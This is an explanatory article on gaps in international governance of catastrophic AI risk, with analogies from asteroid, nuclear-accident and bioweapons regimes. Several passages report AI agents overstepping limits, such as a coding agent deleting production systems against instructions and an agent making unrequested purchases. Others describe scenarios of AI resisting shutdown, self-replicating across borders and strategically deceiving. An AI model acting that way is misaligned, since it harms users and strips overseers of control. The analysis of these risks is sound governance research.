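# Gaps in international AI governance and responsibility for catastrophic risk

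## Who governs AI internationally and what may fall between them

International AI governance consists of the treaties, institutions and regular meetings through which states try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence across borders. No single organisation heads it. A United Nations panel assesses the science, an office of the European Commission supervises the makers of large models, a European treaty deals with human rights, and a network of national institutes works on testing methods. Each body has a *mandate*, meaning the tasks and powers its founders formally gave it and the limits on them. Much like climate policy, international AI governance is what scholars of international relations call a *regime complex*, a set of partly overlapping institutions that deal with one issue without a hierarchy among them.

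This arrangement has raised concern that the gravest risks from AI, above all a loss of human control over advanced systems, may fall outside every institution's mandate. If so, no institution would have to act on them, and none could be held accountable for failing to act.

The concern is catastrophic risk from frontier AI. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change as the technology improves. Very few places can build such models. According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, the United States holds 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China holds 15%. *Catastrophic risk* means the risk of harm too great for ordinary national emergency response to absorb. There is no generally agreed threshold in money or lives. A United States statute,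 quoted in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), counts events as global catastrophes if they "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

### Who does what in late 2026

| Body | Task | Powers and limits |
|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Assesses evidence on AI, frontier systems included | Scientific reports; no power to regulate |
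| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Brings governments and others together to discuss AI policy | Discussion only |
| UN Security Council | Debates AI as a matter of international peace and security | Can bind states; has dealt mainly with conflict and misuse |
| OECD and G7 processes | Principles for AI policy; a code of conduct for developers of advanced systems | Voluntary |
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binds states that join; centres on public authorities and firms acting for them |
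| International network of AI safety institutes | Joint work on measuring and evaluating advanced models | No authority over developers; members set their own priorities |
| EU AI Office | Oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act | Binding law, tied to the EU market |

The UN's AI panel and Dialogue cover a broad subject but have little power. At the panel's first meeting, Secretary-General António Guterres told its members that their mandate was "intentionally broad" and ran from frontier systems to effects already visible in societies and economies (United Nations, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). But its 40 experts can only report, and the Dialogue, which drew delegations from 163 countries to its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026, can only hold discussions. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's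 UN mission who helped create both bodies, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that states will have only one chance, in 2027 or 2028, to review them and perhaps give them "more teeth".

The Security Council has the powers that the panel lacks, but it has mostly considered AI in relation to war. Its open debate on 24 November 2026 was about resolving conflicts, and India's statement there focused on autonomous weapons and the possible misuse of AI by terrorists, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). WAM's *UN Security Council urges action against digital abuses targeting children in conflicts* (2026) reports that a month earlier the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2832, on children in armed conflict and the digital technologies that parties use against them.

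The rest of the UN keeps civil and military AI apart. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a rights-based track that runs from UNESCO's 2021 ethics recommendation to the new panel, and a separate track of resolutions and expert talks on weapons. The AI resolution that a General Assembly committee adopted in November 2026, by 79 votes to 57 with 42 abstentions, explicitly excludes military uses (CNews, *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ*, 2026). An AI system that escapes its developer's control in peacetime, without a hostile user, is a civil accident with consequences for security, so it fits neither track well.

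The Council of Europe's 46 member states negotiated its AI convention with the EU and 11 outside states, including the United States. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* lists the protection of democratic institutions and the labelling of AI-generated content among its provisions. The convention covers public bodies and the companies that act for them, according to SUD.UA's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. A private laboratory that trains a frontier model on its own account is not the typical case it addresses.

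### Loss of control and its degrees

*Loss of control* means a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Official definitions differ on how severe the situation must be. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a companion to the AI Act, refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, uses the term only when systems are outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". Read literally, the EU definition covers a coding assistant that ignores an instruction today, while the report's definition does not.

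Stix and colleagues, at the safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to sort this out by asking what researchers describe when they describe loss of control. They went through 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies and kept the passages that set out a scenario in causal detail and fitted at least one of four official definitions. That left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They placed the 12 on two axes: severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Damage in dollars served as the measure of both, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100:

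score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The top of the scale, $550 trillion, stands for human extinction. From the plot they drew three degrees.

- **Deviation** causes some harm and is easy to contain. Their examples are a coding system that wiped a production database against explicit instructions, and an OpenAI agent that bought goods when its user had asked only for the cheapest option. The upper limit is $1.4 billion of damage, or 62 on the scale. It comes from a 2011 United States risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event from $1 billion upwards; the rest is inflation.
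- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal while hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, until people pull the systems offline.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. The other four scenarios belong here.

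Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control, since none of the concrete scenarios fell below the $1.4 billion line. They also say that none of the boundaries is exact. One weakness for international use is that the lower line comes from American homeland-security planning, and a loss that the United States would barely call a national event could overwhelm a small economy. Another is that the plot does not distinguish a severe but brief event from a severe and lasting one, because each scenario has the same dollar figure on both axes.

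The division is still useful for thinking about institutions. After a bounded loss of control, institutions can still warn other states, contain the system, find out what happened and compensate the victims. Strict loss of control leaves no chance to respond, so everything depends on work done beforehand. Stix and colleagues add that strict loss of control could begin in one country and reach all of them, which gives every state an interest in what the few host states permit.

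### How plausible such scenarios are

Researchers disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Stix and colleagues think it very likely that society will face a loss-of-control threat at some point, but they base this on theoretical reasoning and give no probability. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, said at the launch of its preliminary report that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as capabilities grow, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Someone who thinks such harm is unlikely could still agree with that statement.

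In October 2026 Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, published what they present as the first structured grading of the experimental evidence. They started from published accounts of how an AI system might come to seek power and resist correction, and extracted eight properties that such a system would need or that would make it more dangerous:

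- agency, the ability to plan and act without supervision;
- autonomous replication;
- goal misgeneralisation, where a model learns an unintended goal that looked right in training;
- persuasion;
- reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how training scores success;
- self-preservation;
- situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances;
- strategic deception.

They then selected 19 studies from searches up to August 2025. Three of the authors separately scored each pairing of a study with a property on whether the test measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They settled differences by majority vote. A single score of "insufficient" made the finding "speculative". Otherwise, the finding was rated plausible or implausible, depending on which way the evidence pointed,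 and this rating was "weakly" held if the scores were mostly cautionary and "highly" held if they were mostly good.

Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible. Autonomous replication was rated speculative, because the two available studies contradicted each other, and situational awareness was rated weakly implausible. No study received the top grade as evidence for any property, though one received it as evidence against situational awareness. No study scored well on whether its results would carry over to real use.

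Uuk and colleagues stress that "weakly plausible" grades the evidence and is not a probability. They give the same grade to strategic deception, based on seven assessments, and to goal misgeneralisation, based on one. With stricter scoring, only strategic deception would keep the grade; with more generous scoring, deception and agency would both rise to "highly plausible". The researchers chose studies partly for their influence and acknowledge that this favours striking positive results. Three of the six list the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, among their affiliations, though their modest conclusion does not read much like advocacy.

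The review could also understate the risk for other reasons. It covers models from mid-2025 or earlier, and the AI incidents of 2026 happened too late to be included. It also leaves out the passive route, in which people hand decisions over to AI systems until they can no longer take them back. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) prioritise a related danger, in which an AI agent legitimately deployed by an institution goes beyond its intended task. They cite a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was given a routine repair job in December 2025, deleted and rebuilt the production environment, and caused a 13-hour outage. But they know of no confirmed real-world case of loss of control on which to test their methods.

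This evidence is not enough to call loss of control likely or to dismiss it. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators to keep monitoring the risk without diverting resources from risks with stronger evidence. Whether anyone is responsible for that monitoring is a separate question.

### The worry as an argument

Stated in full, the worry runs as follows.

1. International bodies act only within their mandates.
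2. For loss of control, some needed function lies in no body's mandate.
3. No body answers for that remainder.
4. Overlap among existing bodies will not fill it by itself.
5. So the risk stays unmanaged until someone assigns it.

Step 1 is sounder for expert panels and secretariats than for political organs. The UN Charter does not mention AI, but the Security Council still took the subject up. Member states can also propose a General Assembly resolution at any time, as Oweke pointed out to Stokel-Walker. Disagreement holds such organs back. In the Council in September 2026, the United States rejected global governance of AI while China called for restrictions and close cooperation, CNews reported.

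The argument depends mostly on step 2. "Function" here means risk assessment, standard-setting, verification, incident notification, response, investigation, and remedy or sanction. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 practitioners, conclude that current governance frameworks do not fit loss of control. Risk-based regulation assumes that someone can foresee the harms, and a regime that relies on learning from experience is of little use if the first serious failure is irreversible. They also find no institution that combines network, financial and institutional data to watch for loss of control. Their diagnosis deserves some caution because they also propose an international monitoring capability.

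However, some rules and institutions do cover loss of control. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies must assess it as one of four systemic risks. California's Senate Bill 53 includes it among the critical incidents that frontier developers must report. Uuk and colleagues note that the remit of South Korea's AI safety institute includes it, whereas the institute's American counterpart concentrates on weapons of mass destruction and cybersecurity. So step 2 fails if it means that nobody has been told to think about the problem. It can only hold for particular functions and actors, such as checks on a laboratory outside the EU's reach, or a duty on one state to warn another.

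Step 3 depends on the meaning of *accountability*, which requires an identified actor to explain its conduct to a forum that can judge it and impose consequences. If no actor had the task, the forum has no one to hold accountable, unless general international law already places a duty on the state that hosts the developer.

WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) cites the UN panel's report that more than 40 governance frameworks and ethical guidelines exist, but that they remain fragmented and rarely tested. This supports step 4 only weakly, because untested frameworks may fail but nobody has shown that they do.

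"Unmanaged" in step 5 is too strong. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN panel, told Stokel-Walker that a few companies and the governments that host them control the brakes. Those companies and governments manage the risk to some degree. The conclusion is that the risk is not managed on behalf of everyone else.

People who make this argument often also claim that a narrow assignment would be enough, in which states give one risk or function to a named body and leave other bodies' powers in place. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, suggested something similar to Stokel-Walker when she singled out detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them as work for the UN. The claim does not follow from the argument's five steps. Someone could accept all of them and still think that only a powerful agency with inspectors would be enough, or that no assignment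 will work while the US government objects. The disagreement is over what is missing. A narrow mandate can easily supply an instruction to act, but it cannot by itself secure access to the laboratories or the consent of the states where they operate.

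## What counts as a coverage gap

A *coverage gap* is a governance function that is needed for a given risk and set of actors, but that no body has both the mandate and the means to perform. Gaps can be found by making a table for the risk, with a row for each function and a column for each group of actors that could cause the harm. Each cell names the body with the mandate and means to perform that function for that group, and an empty cell is a gap. The claim that no outside body may inspect a certain group of laboratories for loss-of-control risk is specific enough to check this way, while "nobody governs AI" is too vague.

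A body belongs in a cell only if a law or founding document gives it the task and it can carry the task out. To do so, it needs legal powers, access to information, some staff and, if the task is to apply a rule, an existing rule. Bodies at every level count, so a national regulator can fill a cell for companies on its own territory, but not for their competitors abroad.

*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp 2024), a survey first issued in 2019, has similar tables of coverage and gaps for risks that could kill at least a tenth of the world's population. Its entry on asteroids shows why the tables need separate rows, since neither yes nor no would correctly answer whether anyone governs asteroid risk. Space agencies and a UN committee do well at finding and tracking asteroids and at coordinating research on deflection, but there is little preparation for an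 actual impact.

### The seven functions

The rows used here follow a risk from the first suspicion to the settling of accounts.

- Risk assessment means finding out how a harm could come about and how likely it is. Without it, governments do not know which systems deserve attention.
- Standard-setting means deciding what developers and states must do or refrain from doing. An inspector without a standard can describe a laboratory but cannot fault it.
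- Verification means checking from outside that they comply. Companies and states have reasons to flatter their own record, and rivals are unlikely to hold back unless they can see each other doing so.
- Incident notification means telling those who may be harmed, quickly. If a system has copied itself onto servers abroad, the government there may be the last to know.
- Response means containing the event, for instance by disconnecting machines or withdrawing a model.
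- Investigation means establishing what happened and who was responsible, so that other developers can avoid a repeat and victims know whom to pursue.
- Remedy or sanction means compensating the victims and penalising those at fault. Without it, a developer can ignore the other six at little cost.

How much each row matters depends on the risk. For strict loss of control, which leaves no chance to respond, the first three functions and early reports of near misses matter most.

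Other lists of functions are possible, and the choice of list affects which gaps are found. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses four: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing the benefits of AI, and collective security. Benefit-sharing is not among the seven functions used here because a failure to share benefits, however unjust, does not leave a catastrophe unmanaged. Collective security is a very broad category that includes deterrence, response and preparation for existential risks, so a body that only coordinated emergency response could appear to fill it even if nobody carried out investigations.

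### Why a cell is empty

In the simplest kind of coverage gap, no institution has a mandate. In 2019, Rhodes and Kemp described the development of machine intelligence at or above the human level as "ungoverned" in international law. EU law has since filled part of this gap for companies that sell in Europe.

A body can also have a mandate but no rules. States may keep a subject on a conference agenda for years without adopting anything, which leaves the verification and sanction rows empty too, because there is nothing to verify or enforce. In other cases, such as biological weapons, states have agreed on a rule but never created a body to check compliance.

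Other gaps arise where rules exist but cover only some states or activities. A treaty binds only the states that join. Rhodes and Kemp could find few international agreements on information security, and one of them, under the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, had six members. Even an AI treaty with 190 parties would leave out most of the world's AI supercomputing power if the United States and China did not join. Rules may also exclude activities, as the General Assembly committee's AI resolution does with military uses. A law that takes effect when a company sells a model may not cover a model that the company only uses itself.

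These causes need different remedies. If no body is responsible for a subject, states can assign it to one. But assigning further responsibilities under an existing treaty changes nothing for the states that matter if they have refused to join it.

### Faults that are not gaps

Conflicting rules are an overlap in coverage rather than a gap, because more than one authority regulates the same activity. A developer that faces incompatible demands from Brussels and Beijing, for example, is covered by both. The Carnegie Endowment warns that governments can exploit such overlaps by choosing whichever forum suits them. States can also disagree about what a single rule means, as they do about the Chemical Weapons Convention's permission to use some toxic chemicals for law enforcement.

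Underfunding is a matter of degree. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the Chemical Weapons Convention, has a budget of €82.9 million for 2026, of which €33.2 million goes to verification (OPCW, 2025). The Indian delegation complained that a draft of the budget provided for only 210 industry inspections in 2026, when member states had earlier settled on 241 a year. With 210 inspections, the OPCW would still be verifying the convention. If it had a mandate to inspect but no inspectors, its cell would count as empty, because the definition requires means as well as a mandate. Deciding where between these two cases a shortage becomes a gap takes judgement.

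A breached rule is different from a coverage gap. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine, in violation of the chemical weapons ban, and asked other members to support an OPCW effort to identify those responsible. Both the rule and the OPCW already exist. If the members refuse, the investigation will stop short for political reasons, and a new treaty on riot control agents would not help.

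### Two weapons conventions

Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human approving each strike. States discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that has separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, but none on autonomous weapons. Humanitarian law still applies to them. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) points out that this law already obliges the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them.

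On 21 November 2026 the parties to the UN talks on killer robots agreed to work for two more years on a possible accord. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that they undertook to "elaborate" it, a wording adopted after some delegations objected to "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* has the conference president's account). An expert group will draft the text and may recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel did not, and the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new measure, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

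The standard-setting cell for autonomous weapons is therefore filled, because general law applies and a group has the task of writing something more specific. The convention's parties have the means to set standards but lack agreement on autonomous weapons. Any member can block a decision, yet the parties managed to ban blinding lasers, and treating a veto as a lack of means would disqualify a large part of international diplomacy.

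The convention's coverage is weaker in the verification and sanction rows. Rhodes and Kemp note that it has no power to enforce its decisions. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that procedural disputes at the November conference prevented the parties from reviewing how well they implement the convention.

Most states could try to write a treaty elsewhere. According to the same report, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. They might get rules sooner, but if Russia and the United States stayed out, the rules would not cover two of the states whose weapons prompted them.

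The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 clearly prohibits biological weapons, but no organisation checks compliance with it. When Rhodes and Kemp made their survey, the convention had a support unit of three, while the OPCW had around 500 staff. In February 2026, negotiators agreed to expand the unit's role but left the number of new posts blank, according to CBW Events (2026), a service that reports on the talks. New posts alone would not close the verification gap, because the unit has no authority to inspect anything. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes an annual meeting of the parties that lasts three days and deals with matters such as budgets and the unit's report.

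States tried to negotiate a binding protocol to strengthen the convention in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001. In 2022 they set up a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegations had formally or informally accepted 93.5% of the group's draft report by late August. However, the passages on verification concern only what future discussions might cover. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the last session for 7 to 11 December 2026. Even if delegations agree on everything there, the convention will still lack verification measures, though it will have a process that might one day produce them. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

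Biological weapons are better covered elsewhere in the table. The UN Secretary-General has a mechanism for investigating their alleged use, with a roster of experts and laboratories, and UNODA's *UNSGM newsletter* (2026) records three training courses for the experts so far that year. A state that suspects secret production can complain to the Security Council under Article VI of the convention, but any permanent member can veto an investigation. Biological weapons are therefore governed, although nobody verifies the ban.

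An empty cell also does not prove that harm will follow. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) observes that biological weapons have not spread over the past half-century as many feared they would, and gives the convention much of the credit. It adds that the science has changed fundamentally since then, which makes that record a weaker guide to the future.

### The unreleased model and the idle regulator

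A company might train a frontier model, never sell it, and use it only for its own research. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the Act's obligations, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the Act covers this model. California's Senate Bill 53 goes further on this point by requiring large frontier developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

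For a Californian company, the risk-assessment cell is not quite empty. But the company writes the assessment itself, the bill does not require an outside audit, and no foreign government has a right to see the summary, so verification and cross-border notification are both missing. For a company in a country without any such law, the column may be empty except for whatever general duty international law places on its government to prevent serious harm abroad.

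Suppose a serious incident occurs at a company within the jurisdiction of the EU's AI Office, and the office does nothing. This is not a coverage gap, because the office has the task and the power to act. The European Parliament or a court can ask it why it didn't, which would be impossible if the task were assigned to no one. The reason for the inaction can still reveal a gap elsewhere. If the office did not know about the incident because no one had to report it, the gap is in incident notification. If it knew but had no one able to examine the model, it lacked the means to investigate. If the law allowed it to act but did not require it to, the mandate has a defect that more staff would not fix.

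### A worked example

Suppose an AI system copies itself onto computers in several countries and keeps running after its developer tries to stop it. Suppose also that three international bodies exist. A science panel reviews the risks of civilian AI worldwide. A treaty board with 60 member states sets rules for models sold in those states, and it inspects and can fine the companies that make them. Companies in member states must also report any escape to the board and submit to its investigation, even if the model was never sold. A network of national cyber-emergency teams cleans up affected machines, regardless of where the incident began.

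| Function | Company in a member state, model on sale | Same company, model kept in-house | Company in a non-member state, selling only at home | Military laboratory in a member state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Panel | Panel | Panel | – |
| Standard-setting | Board | – | – | – |
| Verification | Board | – | – | – |
| Incident notification | Board | Board | – | – |
| Response | Network | Network | Network | Network |
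| Investigation | Board | Board | – | – |
| Remedy or sanction | Board | – | – | – |

Half of the 28 cells are empty, but few people would consider all 28, and the gaps they find depend on which cells they consider. A board official who considers only models on sale will find complete coverage. For models kept in-house, however, standards, verification and sanctions are missing, so a company could avoid all three by delaying a release. An emergency planner who considers only response will find no gaps. Someone using the Carnegie Endowment's four functions could mistake the network's presence in every column for collective security and would miss the lack of investigations. Someone whose main fear is strict loss of control will look mostly at the first three rows, where only five of 12 cells are filled.

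All of these people are reading the same table correctly. A claim that a risk is "covered" or "uncovered" means little unless the person making it specifies the functions and actors.

### When a gap matters

One objection to this freedom is that anyone can make any risk look neglected by adding enough rows and columns. For example, AI systems escaping from laboratories with fewer than 50 employees would count as a gap because no treaty deals with them specifically. Conversely, dozens of existing frameworks appear to cover a subject as broad as "AI".

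One way to test an apparent coverage gap is to describe it more broadly until it falls within an existing body's remit. If that body would do the same work with adequate powers, the gap was only a matter of wording. This test removes most of the case for a relief agency devoted to asteroids. As Rhodes and Kemp point out, the aftermath of a large impact would resemble that of a supervolcano or a nuclear winter, and general disaster agencies would face much the same job. They may be badly prepared for it, but that is a weakness in disaster response generally.

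This check closes some of the gaps for loss of control and leaves others open. If the risk is widened to "cyber incidents", part of the response row fills up, since an emergency team can disconnect compromised machines whether a criminal or an AI system took them over. However broadly the risk is described, though, the same team has no authority to examine a model inside a foreign laboratory before anything has gone wrong.

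A remaining gap matters only if filling it would change what happens. The actors in its column must be able to cause the harm, and no other filled cell may already serve the same purpose. A column for hobbyists fails the first condition because they cannot train frontier models. Models kept in-house meet both conditions. Only a few companies can build the most capable systems, and they use them internally before any inspection tied to a sale takes place.

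How much the gap matters depends on how likely the harm is, and the experimental evidence on loss of control is still weak. Someone who puts the chance near zero can agree that no existing arrangement covers verification and still object to paying for an inspector.

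## Risks that had no international owner before AI

An *orphan risk* is a recognised risk for which no international body holds lead responsibility. If states give it a *designated owner*, that body must act on the risk, or see that others do, and answer for the result. Orphan risks often have coverage gaps, but they don't have to. Several bodies may together perform every needed function, with nobody responsible for noticing if one of them stops. A risk that has an owner can also have gaps, because the owner's powers may be so weak that most of the needed functions go unperformed.

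Most global catastrophic risks probably have no international owner. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN's disaster-risk office, Sundaram and Mani (2025) find that such risks tend to be governed one hazard at a time. They think it is almost impossible to say with certainty who would have the duty to act in a global catastrophe, because none has happened yet. In smaller disasters, that duty falls largely on the state concerned.

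Asteroid impacts, nuclear accidents and the displacement of people within their own countries have each acquired an international owner, or at least a partial one. Solar geoengineering and super-volcanic eruptions still have none. Nuclear accidents and displacement rarely threaten the whole world, but they happen often enough to show how international ownership works in practice.

### Asteroid impact

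Astronomers had a working system for finding asteroids long before any government had a duty to warn others about them. Observatories sent their measurements to the Minor Planet Center, a clearing house run by the Smithsonian Astrophysical Observatory in the United States, and NASA funded the main searches. By 2011, astronomers had found about 93% of the estimated 981 near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, according to the United Nations' *Final report of the Action Team on Near-Earth Objects* (2012). An impact by one of these could cool the whole planet. NASA, a national agency, had therefore done much of the work of finding the most dangerous asteroids without an international mandate.

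Nobody was obliged to warn the countries in an asteroid's path, and governments had no procedure for deciding whether to deflect one. In 2001 the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space set up an action team of experts to look for such gaps. A panel convened by the Association of Space Explorers, an astronauts' organisation, proposed three new bodies in 2008: a network to issue warnings, a group to plan deflection missions, and a group to authorise and oversee those missions.

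The United Nations' *Draft recommendations of the Action Team on Near-Earth Objects* (2011) took up all three ideas. The experts argued that a deflection mission takes so long that governments may have to commit to one before they know whether the asteroid will hit. Without an agreed way to decide, they might act too late to deflect it and have only evacuation left. The draft therefore called for early talks on the roles of the Security Council and the General Assembly. It also ruled out any cost to the UN budget.

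A year later, the final plan no longer included the oversight body. As Johnson and Koschny describe the plan in *Recommendations of the Action Team on NEOs for an International Response*, the outer space committee "may choose to appoint" a temporary advisory group if a credible threat appears. The plan kept the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which links observatories and orbit specialists, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), which brings together space agencies. It also included a group to prepare for disasters on the ground.

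On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 18 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured more than a thousand people, mostly with broken glass. The action team had finished its report two months earlier, and the UN subcommittee due to consider it was already in session in Vienna. The explosion therefore didn't start the process that led to the two groups, which began work in 2014, though it may have made agreement easier. Its clearest effect was on one of the numerical thresholds that the groups later adopted, which appear in IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN)* (2017).

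| Action | Probability of impact | Size of object | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Above 1% | Above 10 m | No limit |
| Governments begin preparations on the ground | Above 10% | Above 20 m | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG begins planning missions | Above 1% | Above 50 m | Within 50 years |

IAWN and SMPAG describe the 1% figure as a compromise between raising needless alarm and warning too late. They chose 10 metres because the effects of most larger objects could reach the ground. The 20-metre limit for ground preparations reflects the surprising amount of damage at Chelyabinsk. Mission planning starts at a lower probability and further ahead of a possible impact than ground preparations do, because a spacecraft may first have to visit and measure the asteroid.

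The arrangement's first real test was asteroid 2024 YR4, which a telescope in Chile reported on 27 December 2024. Three centres, including one at NASA and one at the European Space Agency, calculate the chance of an impact from observations that astronomers submit. Once all three agreed that it exceeded 1%, the steering committee of the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) began to coordinate a formal warning, according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group*. IAWN issued the notice, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), on 29 January. It put the probability of impact at 1.3% and the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres, and said blast damage could reach 50 kilometres from the point of impact. According to the Global Challenges Foundation, which works on catastrophic risk, the UN Office for Outer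 Space Affairs then notified every member state, the first such notice since the General Assembly endorsed the arrangement in 2015.

Two days after the warning, SMPAG held a special meeting. The asteroid's estimated size range included SMPAG's 50-metre threshold, and the space agencies decided that it was too early to act. They met again on 5 February, when the impact probability was 1.6%, and still thought it too early to recommend any missions. The warning network, IAWN, meanwhile decided to write to governments again if the probability rose above 10%, the threshold for preparations on the ground, or fell below 1% (*20th Meeting of the Steering Committee*).

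The probability peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, dropped below 1% three days later and had reached 0.004% by 23 February. This pattern is normal because new observations shrink the region where the asteroid could be on the critical date, so the Earth takes up a growing share of that region until the region no longer includes it. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave the all-clear on 24 February.

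The warning system worked as intended. Governments heard about the danger from one source, with an impact probability that three centres had calculated, and they were told when the danger had passed. But the probability never came near 10%, so no one had to order preparations on the ground or pay for a spacecraft. The asteroid could have landed along a strip running from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia. A deflection that fell short could have moved the impact from one country on that strip to another, and no body has the authority to decide whether to take that risk.

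SMPAG can only advise. The 2017 status report lists no African or South American agency among its members, though the group had grown to 20 members by October 2025, according to the Global Challenges Foundation. The report also mentions no separate group for disasters on the ground. The arrangement is financially vulnerable because it depends on voluntary contributions, especially from the United States, and Rhodes and Kemp asked what would happen if a major partner withdrew. Responsibility for asteroid warnings is now assigned, but defence still depends on whichever space agencies are able and willing to attempt it.

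### Nuclear accidents

When a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told no one abroad. Workers at a Swedish power station found radioactive contamination two days later, and the Soviet government announced the accident that evening.

Several organisations already dealt with parts of the problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promoted nuclear power, published safety standards and inspected nuclear material to check that states did not divert it to weapons. Health and weather organisations knew how to study radiation and the movement of a radioactive cloud. Some neighbouring states had agreed to warn each other. Yet no general treaty required a state to report an accident whose fallout might cross its border. The IAEA had published guidelines on notification and emergency assistance in the two years before the accident, but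 states could ignore them.

Chernobyl changed that within five months. Government experts met in Vienna in July and August 1986 and drafted two conventions, drawing on the guidelines. The IAEA's member states adopted both on 26 September. The Convention on Early Notification came into force in October, and the Convention on Assistance the following February. States made the IAEA the channel for accident reports and requests for help rather than creating a new organisation.

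The first convention applies when a release of radioactive material has crossed a border, or may do so, and could affect the safety of people in another state. A state must then immediately notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, of the time, place and nature of the accident, and follow up with the technical information they need to protect themselves. Under the second convention, a state can ask other states or the IAEA for help. Each state that receives a request decides whether it can help and on what terms, and the requesting state normally directs the work on its own territory.

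Notification still depends largely on the state where the accident happens, which has the first information and makes the first judgement about whether the release could affect its neighbours. The IAEA cannot enter the site to check, and it cannot penalise a state that stays silent. The notification convention does not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although they may do so voluntarily.

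A nuclear accident can still go unreported, as a case in 2017 showed. That autumn, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally. Measurements and wind patterns pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of an accident that could explain the readings, and none reported one. Russia denied that its plant was the source. The levels over most of Europe were too low to endanger health, so it is debatable whether the duty to notify applied, and the IAEA had no means of settling the question.

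Of the seven functions, the 1986 conventions covered incident notification and part of response. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, addressed prevention less strictly, by having member states submit reports on their civilian power reactors for other members to review. Rhodes and Kemp doubt that responders could scale up the accident arrangements to deal with the aftermath of a nuclear war.

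### Internally displaced people

UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, has a mandate to protect people who flee a war across a border. For most of its history, it had no general mandate for those who fled the same war but stayed in their own country. By 2005, conflicts had displaced more than 20 million people internally, over twice the number of refugees in UNHCR's care. Their governments were responsible for them, though some of those governments had driven them from their homes.

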